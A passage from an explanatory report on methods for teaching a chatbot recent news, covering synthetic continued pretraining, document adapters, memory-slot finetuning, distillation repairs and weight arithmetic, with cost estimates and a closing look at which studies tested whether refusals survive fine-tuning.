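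When the researchers trained the model on 16 times as many articles, still less than 2% of Wikipedia, it recalled far fewer of the facts in the original set. They restored its recall by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and training on equal amounts of ordinary pretraining text and synthetic Wikipedia text.

The researchers then applied this recipe to all 6 million articles. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of a broader set of obscure questions, up from 7.3% and close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They generated a trillion tokens and trained on 8 trillion in total, more than half of the 15 trillion used to pretrain a leading open model from 2024.

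### A model that learns to write its own notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better study material. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes several lists of its implications. Software trains a separate LoRA adapter on each list, then tests each adapted model with questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model then trains on the list that led to the best score, which makes it more likely to write similar lists in future.

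The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passage. Training on the passage alone raised the score to only 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, the model's notes raised the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. When the model trained on 200 passages together, the score was 43.8%.

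Testing one list takes 30–45 seconds because it requires a small training run. Two rounds, each with 50 passages and five lists per passage, produce 500 lists, which take roughly four to six hours to test one after another. For a model of Grok's size, each test would mean updating more than a trillion weights. The developer could train a smaller model to write the lists, but each practice passage would still need questions and answers, which news articles don't come with. Zweiger and colleagues suggest having the model write those as well.

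SEAL doesn't solve forgetting, since the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones. The model also has less freedom than "self-adapting" implies. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that people designed the template it fills in.

### What a day's news might cost

EntiGraph's figures allow a rough estimate for a chatbot whose weights are updated daily. Most of the inputs below are assumptions, and SpaceXSI may well have different numbers.

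| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| News per day | 10 million tokens | Assumption, equal to 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens |
| Expansion | 350 times | EntiGraph's ratio, assumed to suit news |
| Training text | 3.5 billion tokens | 10 million × 350, read once, with no older text |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Assumption about how many weights each token uses |
| Operations per parameter per token | 6 | Common rule of thumb for training |
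| Total operations | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 6 × 100 billion × 3.5 billion |
| Speed of one GPU | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | Assumption, about 40% of an H100's advertised peak |
| Training time | About 1,460 GPU-hours | Total operations divided by speed |

A thousand GPUs would finish the run in about an hour and a half. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $4,400, close to the $5,000 in the earlier example for starting a million conversations with the same cached articles.

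The earlier estimate for a monthly web update was much higher, at 20,000 chip-hours, mainly because it assumed that every token used all 1.5 trillion weights.

The estimate is probably too low even for the training run. EntiGraph's training processed 6,090 tokens a second on eight chips, which by the same rule of thumb is about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations a second for each chip, less than a tenth of the assumed speed. At that rate, the daily run would take about 16,000 GPU-hours. A company with good engineers should do much better than a small academic project, but a very large model has to be split across many chips, which slows training. Training on the text twice and mixing in 10% older text, as EntiGraph did, would more than double the time at either speed.

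The table also leaves out the computation needed to write the synthetic text. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the same model wrote all 3.5 billion tokens, that would add about a third to the operations. The increase in chip time could be larger, since chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, and the model has to read the article each time it writes something new about it. A smaller model would need less computation but might make more mistakes. Yang, Band and colleagues checked a sample of EntiGraph's text by hand and found no false statements, but GPT-4 had written it from finished books, and early news reports are often incomplete and contradictory.

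The estimate also leaves out post-training and testing, which would have to be repeated with every update. There is no evidence that a model can learn hundreds of such daily batches in sequence. EntiGraph trained on all its documents together, and O'Neill and colleagues stopped at twenty facts.

### New facts and invented answers

Teaching a model new facts may also encourage it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the question-answer pairs in a fine-tuning set contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned the new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to invent answers rose in proportion to how many it learned. A common explanation is that such examples train the model to state things its earlier knowledge doesn't support.

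This is a problem for news updates, since they are meant to teach mostly facts the model doesn't know. A developer could limit the effect by stopping training before the model has learned the unfamiliar examples, but then the model wouldn't know the news.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises follow-up work that gives two further explanations. The first is that when a model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If so, adding unanswerable questions to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct reply, might help. The second is that learning a new fact makes its words more probable even where they are irrelevant. This would fit the wrong answers in the O'Neill experiment that contained material from later facts.

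The EntiGraph experiment is more encouraging. After training Llama on the synthetic text, Yang, Band and colleagues gave it ordinary instruction training and asked it to summarise the books from memory. As they asked for more detail, the model included more of the main points with only a small increase in false claims, at rates similar to those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model trained on the original text alone made more false claims and added few main points.

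The two results are compatible. In the EntiGraph experiment, the model learned the new facts from documents before it was trained to behave as an assistant, while Gekhman and colleagues added new facts as question-answer pairs during fine-tuning. They conclude that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently. But the summaries in the EntiGraph experiment covered only books the model had trained on, so they don't show whether it had started inventing answers about other subjects. A developer could test for this before and after each update by asking the model about elections in countries that don't exist and counting how often it names a winner.

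## Storing new knowledge apart from the main weights

Continued pretraining and model editing both write news into weights that the model also uses for everything else. Several newer methods store the news separately, where it should interfere less with the model's other knowledge and be easier to remove. This works in small tests. A model that learned 1,000 facts in separate memory slots lost much less of its other knowledge than one that learned them through ordinary fine-tuning. But the additions interfere with each other as they accumulate. When one researcher simultaneously switched on adapters made from eight documents, a model's score fell by almost three quarters.

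Transformer explains the idea by comparing language models to the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, so a new memory doesn't overwrite the old ones. The neocortex changes its connections gradually, more like an ordinary neural network. In this comparison, a language model has only a neocortex. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, adds something like a hippocampus, a small module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays the same.

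### Memory slots for single facts

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with a memory layer. This layer replaces one of the model's feed-forward layers with a table of a million slots, each holding a key and a value. For each token, the memory layer finds the 32 keys that best match it and outputs a weighted average of their values. It does this four times in parallel, with different keys. Each token therefore uses only a tiny part of the table, whereas it would use every weight in an ordinary feed-forward layer.

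That isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore trains only the slots that a new fact uses more than ordinary text does. It ranks them with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds words common in one document but rare in others. The score for slot $i$ is

$$s(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

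Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new training text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary web text used for comparison (1,000), and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot.

Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of lookups in the text about Lee's victory but also appears in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/901) ≈ 0.002. A second slot accounts for 0.5% of the lookups but appears in four ordinary batches, so it scores 0.005 × log(1001/5) ≈ 0.026. The method would train the second slot first. In the main test, it changed the 500 highest-scoring slots for each fact and left the rest of the model unchanged.

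Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using 64 paraphrases of each. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the memory slots. It learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

These are percentages of a low starting score. The ordinary model started at about 0.14 out of 1, judging by runs in which training had almost no effect. The methods also used different optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight changes. When the researchers used the same optimiser for all three methods, the memory slots still caused less forgetting, so the optimiser doesn't explain the whole difference. The advantage also held when the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, though the test had only 100 questions.

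Learning a fact can require changing very few slots. In one example, 25 were enough for the model to learn that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. This should make false facts easier to remove, since a developer could save the old values before each update and restore them later. The paper doesn't test this, and removal would become harder as facts began to share slots. If a model learned 4,000 factual changes a day, the rate in the Wikidata test described earlier, and each one changed 500 slots, it would make 2 million slot changes a day in a table of 1 million. Even at 25 slots per fact, the total would reach 1 million in ten days, though a larger table would delay the overlap.

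An ordinary model has no memory layers, so a developer must include them in pretraining or add them later. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to a finished assistant with 0.5 billion parameters. Replacing three of its layers with memory layers damaged the model, so they repaired it with further training on general conversations. Updating only selected slots again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. The replication is partial because they didn't compare the method with LoRA. Full fine-tuning also learned the new facts poorly in their test, so they may not have given it the best settings.

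### An adapter in under a second

A LoRA adapter also keeps new knowledge separate if the developer doesn't merge it into the main weights, but training one for each article takes time, as it did in the SEAL experiments. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a hypernetwork, a model that generates weights for another model. The hypernetwork reads a document and produces an adapter in less than a second.

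Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained the hypernetwork by context distillation on about 3.2 million texts. They adjusted it until a model with the new adapter gave word probabilities close to those of the same model with the text in its context. After this one-time training, the hypernetwork can process documents it has never seen.

On questions about short Wikipedia passages, the adapters for Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, achieved 82.5% of the score the model got with the passage in its context. Results for longer documents ranged from about 85% on one test to roughly half on two others. To remove an article, the operator just stops loading its adapter, although rolling back a live service can involve more than that.

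However, the adapter also affects answers to questions unrelated to its document. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the model unrelated questions. The model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the same sentence was in its context. They suspect this happened because the hypernetwork was trained only with questions about the document it was given. Adding unrelated questions to the training might help. Without a remedy, an adapter about the election could make a chatbot worse at answering questions about cooking.

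Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, tested the released system independently. He isn't a neutral party, because he works for Midbrain, whose own product stores chatbot memories as text. Still, his single-document result is close to Sakana AI's. The model scored 0.740 with the adapter, which is 85% of the 0.870 it scored with the text in context. When the model answered a question correctly with the text but incorrectly with the adapter, 46% of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question about the same passage. For example, a model using an adapter made from an election report might give Ortiz's share of the vote when asked for Lee's.

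The largest test, reported in *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), used DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Document adapters raised the model's accuracy at predicting each next token of the document from 63.4% to 84.9%. The testing software supplied the correct preceding tokens, as in the lenient tests of model editing, and the researchers didn't ask the model any questions about the documents. They work for the company that developed the system. The method worked only up to about 4,000 tokens, the length used in training. At 8,000 tokens the adapter made little difference, and at 16,000 the model did much worse than without one.

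### Changes that rounding removes

Companies often compress a model by storing each weight as one of 16 levels, which takes four bits. Suppose three neighbouring levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A stored 0.3 then represents any weight between 0.25 and 0.35. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval to store new knowledge. Training might move the weight to 0.33, but it still rounds to 0.3, the value in the released file.

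The method trains an adapter and limits what it can do to each weight:

$$w_i = \hat{w}_i + M_i \tanh\!\big(s\,(BA^\top)_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is the released weight, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two grids, and $s$ is a scaling factor. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the change can't exceed $M_i$, which is 0.05 in the example. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model.

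A developer could also recover the old model by keeping a backup or by never merging an ordinary adapter, so the more interesting claim is that limiting the changes reduces forgetting. When Liu and colleagues forced an ordinary update back into the intervals, it did less damage to predictions on unrelated text in all sixteen runs where training hadn't already failed. In separate tests, their method taught Qwen3 and Gemma models 83–99% of a set of real facts.

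Repeated updates were harder. After five later updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first. The small intervals therefore don't prevent forgetting by themselves, but replaying samples of the earlier material raised retention to 84.8%. The intervals also fill up, so the researchers rounded the updated weights to a new file after every second update. This made room for more changes but ended the exact match with the original. In two runs of six updates, an 8-billion-parameter model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But it learned less each time, and its score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other.

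All of these results come from the team that developed the method. The method's guarantee applies only to the released file. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the updated model behaves differently, so safety tests of the original don't carry over to it. A developer can undo an update exactly but still has to test the updated model before release.

### After hundreds of daily additions

A chatbot might only need to store news separately until the next base model learns it in pretraining. If Grok had a new model every month with a cutoff four months before its release, the chatbot would need to keep up to about 150 daily additions. It is hard to decide what it should do with all of them when it gets a question.

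The simplest option is to switch on every adapter at once. Doc-to-LoRA does this by adding up their effects. In Derehag's test, Gemma scored 0.740 with only the relevant document, but 0.198 when seven irrelevant ones were added. Scaling the adapters down raised the score only to 0.301. Irrelevant documents affected a model much less when it had the documents in its context.

A second option is to merge the adapters into one. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the hypernetwork's internal representations of several documents before the hypernetwork produces the adapter. This generally worked better than the other merging methods in the paper, but scores still fell a lot. The table gives scores out of 100 for Doc-to-LoRA and for SHINE, a similar system with a larger base model.

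| Documents in one adapter | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 30.2 |

The researchers didn't test documents that contradict each other, which news reports often do. If Tuesday's report has Ortiz ahead and Wednesday's has Lee winning, a model with both in its context can compare the dates, but a merged adapter may have no clear record of which came later. Old knowledge in the main weights can also conflict with a new adapter. *The Override Gap*, as Derehag summarises it, attributes Doc-to-LoRA's failures in such cases to the adapter favouring the new answer by roughly the same amount for every document. If so, the model would presumably still give the old answer when it had learned that answer very well, such as the name of a long-serving president.

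The third option is to keep the adapters separate and load only the relevant ones. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) trains one adapter for each document, on top of a shared adapter for the general task, to make the document adapters easier to combine. This is close to ordinary search, because the system has to find the right documents' adapters for each question. If it can do that, it could put the documents themselves in the context instead, which would also let the user check the source.

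The adapter also takes up more storage than the text. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter for Gemma-2-2B contains about 2.4 million numbers, or nearly 5 megabytes, while a 1,000-word article takes about 6 kilobytes. The adapter's main advantage is that the model doesn't have to process the article again, but the gain in speed is modest so far. Derehag measured speeds between 0.8 and 1.7 times those of a model reading the documents, depending on the model and how many requests it handled together. The comparison didn't use cached text, which would have made reading faster.

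A developer could avoid combining adapters by making a single one from a daily summary. Derehag found that one adapter made from all the long-term notes about a user gave 39.1% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for the same notes as text and 27.4% for separate adapters added together. But if the summary has to fit in about 4,000 tokens, it could hold little more than the main headlines, which an operator can already put in the system prompt.

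### How near is continual learning?

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning without losing what it already knows. Researchers disagree about how soon models will have it. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years, Transformer reports. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast several months later. The argument is that much of a human worker's value comes from learning on the job, whereas a chatbot can save notes about its mistakes but doesn't update its weights to learn from them.

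That August, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "some evidence" that the problem was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

The experiments in this section don't confirm Douglas's prediction. The longest sequence of updates was 1,824 short passages, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model went through only six updates, though these were larger, and the 284-billion-parameter test didn't involve a sequence. AI companies may have better unpublished methods. Still, the evidence up to late 2026 fits Patel's view better, at least for learning in the weights.

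Others doubt that models need to learn this way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that larger models with more context will eventually do something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models could transform the world even without learning this way.

Part of the disagreement depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Lin and colleagues describe retrieval as the natural solution today for the factual tasks they tested. They developed their method mainly for other kinds of learning, such as a coding assistant improving with experience, where there may be no document to look up. An election result is easy to look up, so a news chatbot has much less to gain from continual learning than a coding assistant.

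## Restoring the assistant after it has learned new documents

Training a finished assistant on new documents tends to make it worse at following instructions. Repeating its post-training would fix this but is expensive. Researchers have tried two cheaper repairs: training the updated model to match its earlier version on ordinary chat prompts, and adding back the change in weights that post-training originally made. Both work fairly well in tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but in those tests researchers almost never checked whether the repaired assistant still refuses harmful requests.

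### Qwen3-8B and the company documents

The clearest example comes from *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025. The company wanted an assistant that could answer questions about its internal documents, so it used them to further train Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter assistant from Alibaba. One test consisted of questions about these documents, which were not in Qwen3-8B's original training data. The other, IF-eval, consists of instructions that software can check, such as a word limit.

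| Stage | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's score on the documents and nearly halved its score on instructions.

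The company couldn't use ordinary replay because it didn't have Qwen3's pretraining data. Instead, it took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had the original Qwen3-8B answer them. Training on these answers preserved the model's behaviour better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. With at least 30% chat in the mix, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no mix preserved all of it, even at 100% chat. Using a LoRA adapter didn't solve the problem, because the model learned less from the documents and still became worse at following instructions.

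Surprisingly, a model gets worse when it trains on its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab confirmed this with Qwen3-32B, whose IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. The suggested explanation is sampling error. If a model begins 80% of its answers with "Yes", a batch of ten might contain nine that do, and training on that batch moves the model slightly towards 90%. The model wrote the remaining answers before training began, so they now come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, and the gap grows as training continues.

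In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training on answers the original model had written in advance still caused forgetting, but there was substantially less forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

### Scoring each word against the earlier model

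On-policy distillation takes this further, because the model always trains on answers it has just written. The company applied it to the 70/30 model, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

1. The updated model writes four answers to each of 64 chat prompts.
2. The earlier model processes each answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to every token. It doesn't write anything itself, so this step is cheap.
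3. Software gives each token a reward, which is the earlier model's log-probability minus the updated model's.
4. Training makes tokens with high rewards more probable and tokens with low rewards less probable. The changed model then answers the next batch of prompts.

On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\big]$$

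Here $\pi_\theta$ is the updated model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier model, which acts as the teacher, and $x_{1..t}$ is the text so far. Reverse KL averages over words the updated model writes, whereas forward KL averages over words the teacher would write.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three words, and a user asks, "Is Lyon in France? Answer yes or no." After training on documents, the model tends to start its answers with "According".

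| First word | Updated model | Earlier model | Reward | Updated model after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 80% | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 | 29% |
| According | 70% | 10% | ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 | 59% |
| Well | 10% | 10% | ln(0.1/0.1) = 0 | 12% |

The reverse KL is the negative of the average reward: −(0.2 × 1.39 − 0.7 × 1.95 + 0.1 × 0) = 1.08. The last column shows the result of one step at a learning rate of 0.5, applied to the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. This step lowers the reverse KL to 0.77. The probability of "Well" rises slightly because its reward of 0 is above the average of −1.08. Further steps bring the model closer to the earlier model's 80%.

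The method rewards only words that the updated model writes, so it can hardly teach a word the model never writes. It therefore can't replace training on the documents, and Thinking Machines Lab used it only after that training.

### Keeping the facts while restoring the manner

The Tulu 3 prompts were unrelated to the company's documents, so the earlier model mostly scored how the updated model answered ordinary requests. The updated model's score on the documents still rose from 36% to 41%, even though the repair could have damaged the document facts, which share weights with everything else. The earlier model can't have supplied these facts, since it hadn't been trained on the documents. The updated model probably got better at answering questions with what it had already learned, though some of the gain may be chance.

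A test by the developers of the training software Miles also suggests that a model's style can change separately from its ability. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that distillation taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reason more briefly, like its teacher, while preserving its performance.

In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the repaired model scored 38 points higher than the model trained only on documents. Mixing in chat data accounted for 34 of those points, and distillation added the other four. The published scores don't show how distillation would have affected the documents-only model, which would have been a harder test.

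Private company documents are also an easy case, because they probably contradict little of what the earlier model learned, whereas news often contradicts it. Suppose a repair prompt is "Who won the latest election?" The updated model gives Lee 90% and Ortiz 10%, while the earlier model, which has learned only the 2022 result, gives Lee 5% and Ortiz 95%. The reward is ln(0.05/0.9) = −2.89 for "Lee" and ln(0.95/0.1) = 2.25 for "Ortiz", so the repair would train the updated model to give the outdated answer. The reward pushes the updated model back toward the earlier one wherever they differ, whether the difference is a lost habit or a corrected fact.

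A developer could remove prompts about elections, but other prompts would have the same effect, such as a request for a toast to the president or a list of this year's public holidays. If the teacher stayed the same, the problem would grow as more of its knowledge became outdated. A better solution might be to put the news in the teacher's context while it scores the answers.

### A teacher with the article in its context

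*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher of this kind, as in context distillation, to teach the new material in the first place. For each question, the teacher gets the article and a worked answer. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Since the teacher is the same assistant with more information, its answers should state the new fact in the assistant's usual manner.

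The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, such as the Myanmar earthquake. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the articles but didn't mention the events.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
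|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

This is one of the best results for training news into a model's weights, since the model nearly matched one that could read the article. The worked answers mattered, though. When the teacher had only the article, the first score was 75%.

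O'Neill and colleagues got much worse results from a similar method, probably because their model learned facts one at a time and had to retain each one through later updates. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on all the disaster articles together. Their model did keep what it had learned through a sequence of updates, but those updates covered three skills rather than successive batches of news.

They also tested Thinking Machines Lab's repair. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, software tool use, or medical questions, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. The table shows the instruction-following scores.

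| Version | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 35.3 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
| After fine-tuning and repair | 52.9 | 59.1 | 67.6 |
| Self-distillation instead | 66.8 | 71.9 | 72.3 |

The repair left the new skills almost unchanged but restored only 38–62% of the lost instruction following. The researchers were comparing the repair with their own method and may have tuned it less carefully. The result was probably also weaker because they didn't mix chat data into the fine-tuning. A developer should therefore probably mix in chat data to prevent as much of the damage as possible, then repair the rest.

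Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the model has to write answers during training. The student can also copy habits from the teacher that don't suit it. It sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

The method depends on how well the teacher uses its context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. This is encouraging for a model of Grok's size, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate that far.

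The evidence on models that reason at length before answering is mixed. Self-distillation raised the medical score of one such model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. However, in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave teachers privileged information, such as the solution to a maths problem. The students' accuracy on competition maths fell in five Qwen3 and OLMo models, by as much as 17% in relative terms. A developer would have to test a reasoning chatbot on long problems after each update, even if the update contained only news.

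The methods also conflict over whether the teacher should change during training. Shenfeld and colleagues got worse results from a fixed teacher because it didn't improve as the student learned, so they use one whose weights gradually follow the student's. In Thinking Machines Lab's repair, the teacher is useful because it doesn't change. A teacher that follows the student might pass on small losses of behaviour over hundreds of daily updates, but nobody has run that many.

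### Forgetting and KL divergence

Why does training on a model's own answers reduce forgetting? Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trace it to how far the model's answers move from the original ones on the new task. They measure this with the forward KL divergence, averaged over the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the updated one.

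They first tested this on a small network that classified pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. The network could solve this task in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%.

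In language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on maths, science questions or tool use, the figure was 71%. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both taught the new skill equally well, because it reweights answers the model already gives and so tends to find a solution close to the original model. When the researchers gave the small network training labels chosen to minimise divergence from the original answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore apparently depends on this divergence, and training on a model's own answers is one way to keep it small.

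Measuring this appeals to developers because it takes only the new material, not a list of every old ability that might be at risk. But these experiments taught skills, which a model can often perform in several equally good ways. A changed fact leaves less choice. If the original model gives Lee 5% and Ortiz 95%, and the update has to reverse those numbers, the divergence on that question is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65, however the developer does the training. The developer can still avoid unnecessary change, such as teaching the model to answer like a newspaper. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the relationship holds or whether it holds in the largest models.

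### Repeating post-training, or adding the old difference

Repeating post-training in full on an updated base model doesn't require an outdated teacher, but it takes the most computation. The Qwen team's figures for teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to reason, cited by Thinking Machines Lab, roughly illustrate the difference. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on a maths competition, while on-policy distillation from a stronger model took 1,800 and reached 74.4%. Distillation needs a good teacher, however, which someone has to train first. Fu, Huang and colleagues report that distillation has since become common in post-training itself, including for GLM-5, so the two routes increasingly overlap.

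Weight arithmetic needs no training at all after the base model has been updated. The developer subtracts the old base model's weights from the old assistant's, which leaves the change that post-training made, and adds that change to the updated base:

$$\Theta'_{\text{assistant}} = \Theta'_{\text{base}} + (\Theta_{\text{assistant}} - \Theta_{\text{base}})$$

If post-training raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and training on newer documents has since moved the base model's weight from 2.0 to 2.5, the new assistant's weight is 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8.

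*Chat Vector* (2023) used this to give Llama 2 the ability to follow instructions after continued pretraining on Chinese text. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning and multiplied the difference by an adjustable factor before adding it.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the difference in weights between the assistant and base versions of Llama 3.0 and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 billion parameters. The score on following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, compared with 80.5% for Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. On competition maths, the new model scored only 29.9%, against 50.3% for Meta's assistant, because the transfer carried over the abilities of the older assistant, which had scored 28.8%. The score on MMLU fell slightly,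 from 66.8% to 65.1%.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model and reached about 95% of the official assistant's average score. A news chatbot also has to keep its ability to call a search tool. On one test of calling software tools, the transferred model scored 82.9%, close to the old assistant's 85.2%. None of these tests covered recent events, so they don't establish that the model retains recent news after the addition.

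This method requires the old and new base models to stay close. Lin and colleagues tested this with five checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each on the same maths problems, then added the resulting weight changes to other checkpoints. The table shows the final checkpoint's score on school maths.

| Difference added to the final checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
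| From step 300,000 | 19.6% |
| From step 600,000 | 17.3% |
| From step 929,000, the end of general web training | 70.3% |
| From halfway through the more specialised stage that followed | 77.1% |
| None, but with direct fine-tuning of the final checkpoint | 75.5% |

A difference from a nearby checkpoint worked slightly better than direct fine-tuning, while one from a distant checkpoint did serious damage. The researchers attribute this to nearby checkpoints being linearly connected, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also work well. Even the bad transfers were useful starting points for further fine-tuning, after which the model with the difference from step 300,000 scored 78.6%.

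A small monthly update to one Grok base model might well leave its weights close enough to the original for weight arithmetic to work. A base model trained from new random weights almost certainly wouldn't be close enough, even with the same architecture, because the two models would use corresponding weights for different things. If SpaceXSI trains each release from scratch, as Musk said it planned to, weight arithmetic won't help between releases. Distillation still could, because it compares the models' word probabilities rather than their weights.

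### Which studies tested refusals

Most of this research measured only whether models follow instructions, not whether they refuse harmful ones. These are different abilities, since a model that obeyed every request could score very well on IF-eval.

| Study | Instruction following | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Yes | No |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No |
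| Lin and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *Chat Vector* | Yes | No, but it measured toxic language |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with two safety datasets |

*Chat Vector* found that the model produced less toxic text after the researchers added the difference than after continued pretraining alone. That is a good sign, but a polite model can still help with a harmful request. Chen and colleagues included the safety datasets because fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Their main results average the safety scores with scores for other abilities, such as maths, so a small average loss could hide a larger one in refusals.

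Some newer methods are meant specifically to restore refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses two teachers, the original assistant for safety and the fine-tuned model for its new task. For news, the updated model could be the teacher on factual questions, which would make outdated answers less likely. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) instead copies a pattern associated with refusal from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned model's, without further training.

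## How harmless training can weaken refusals

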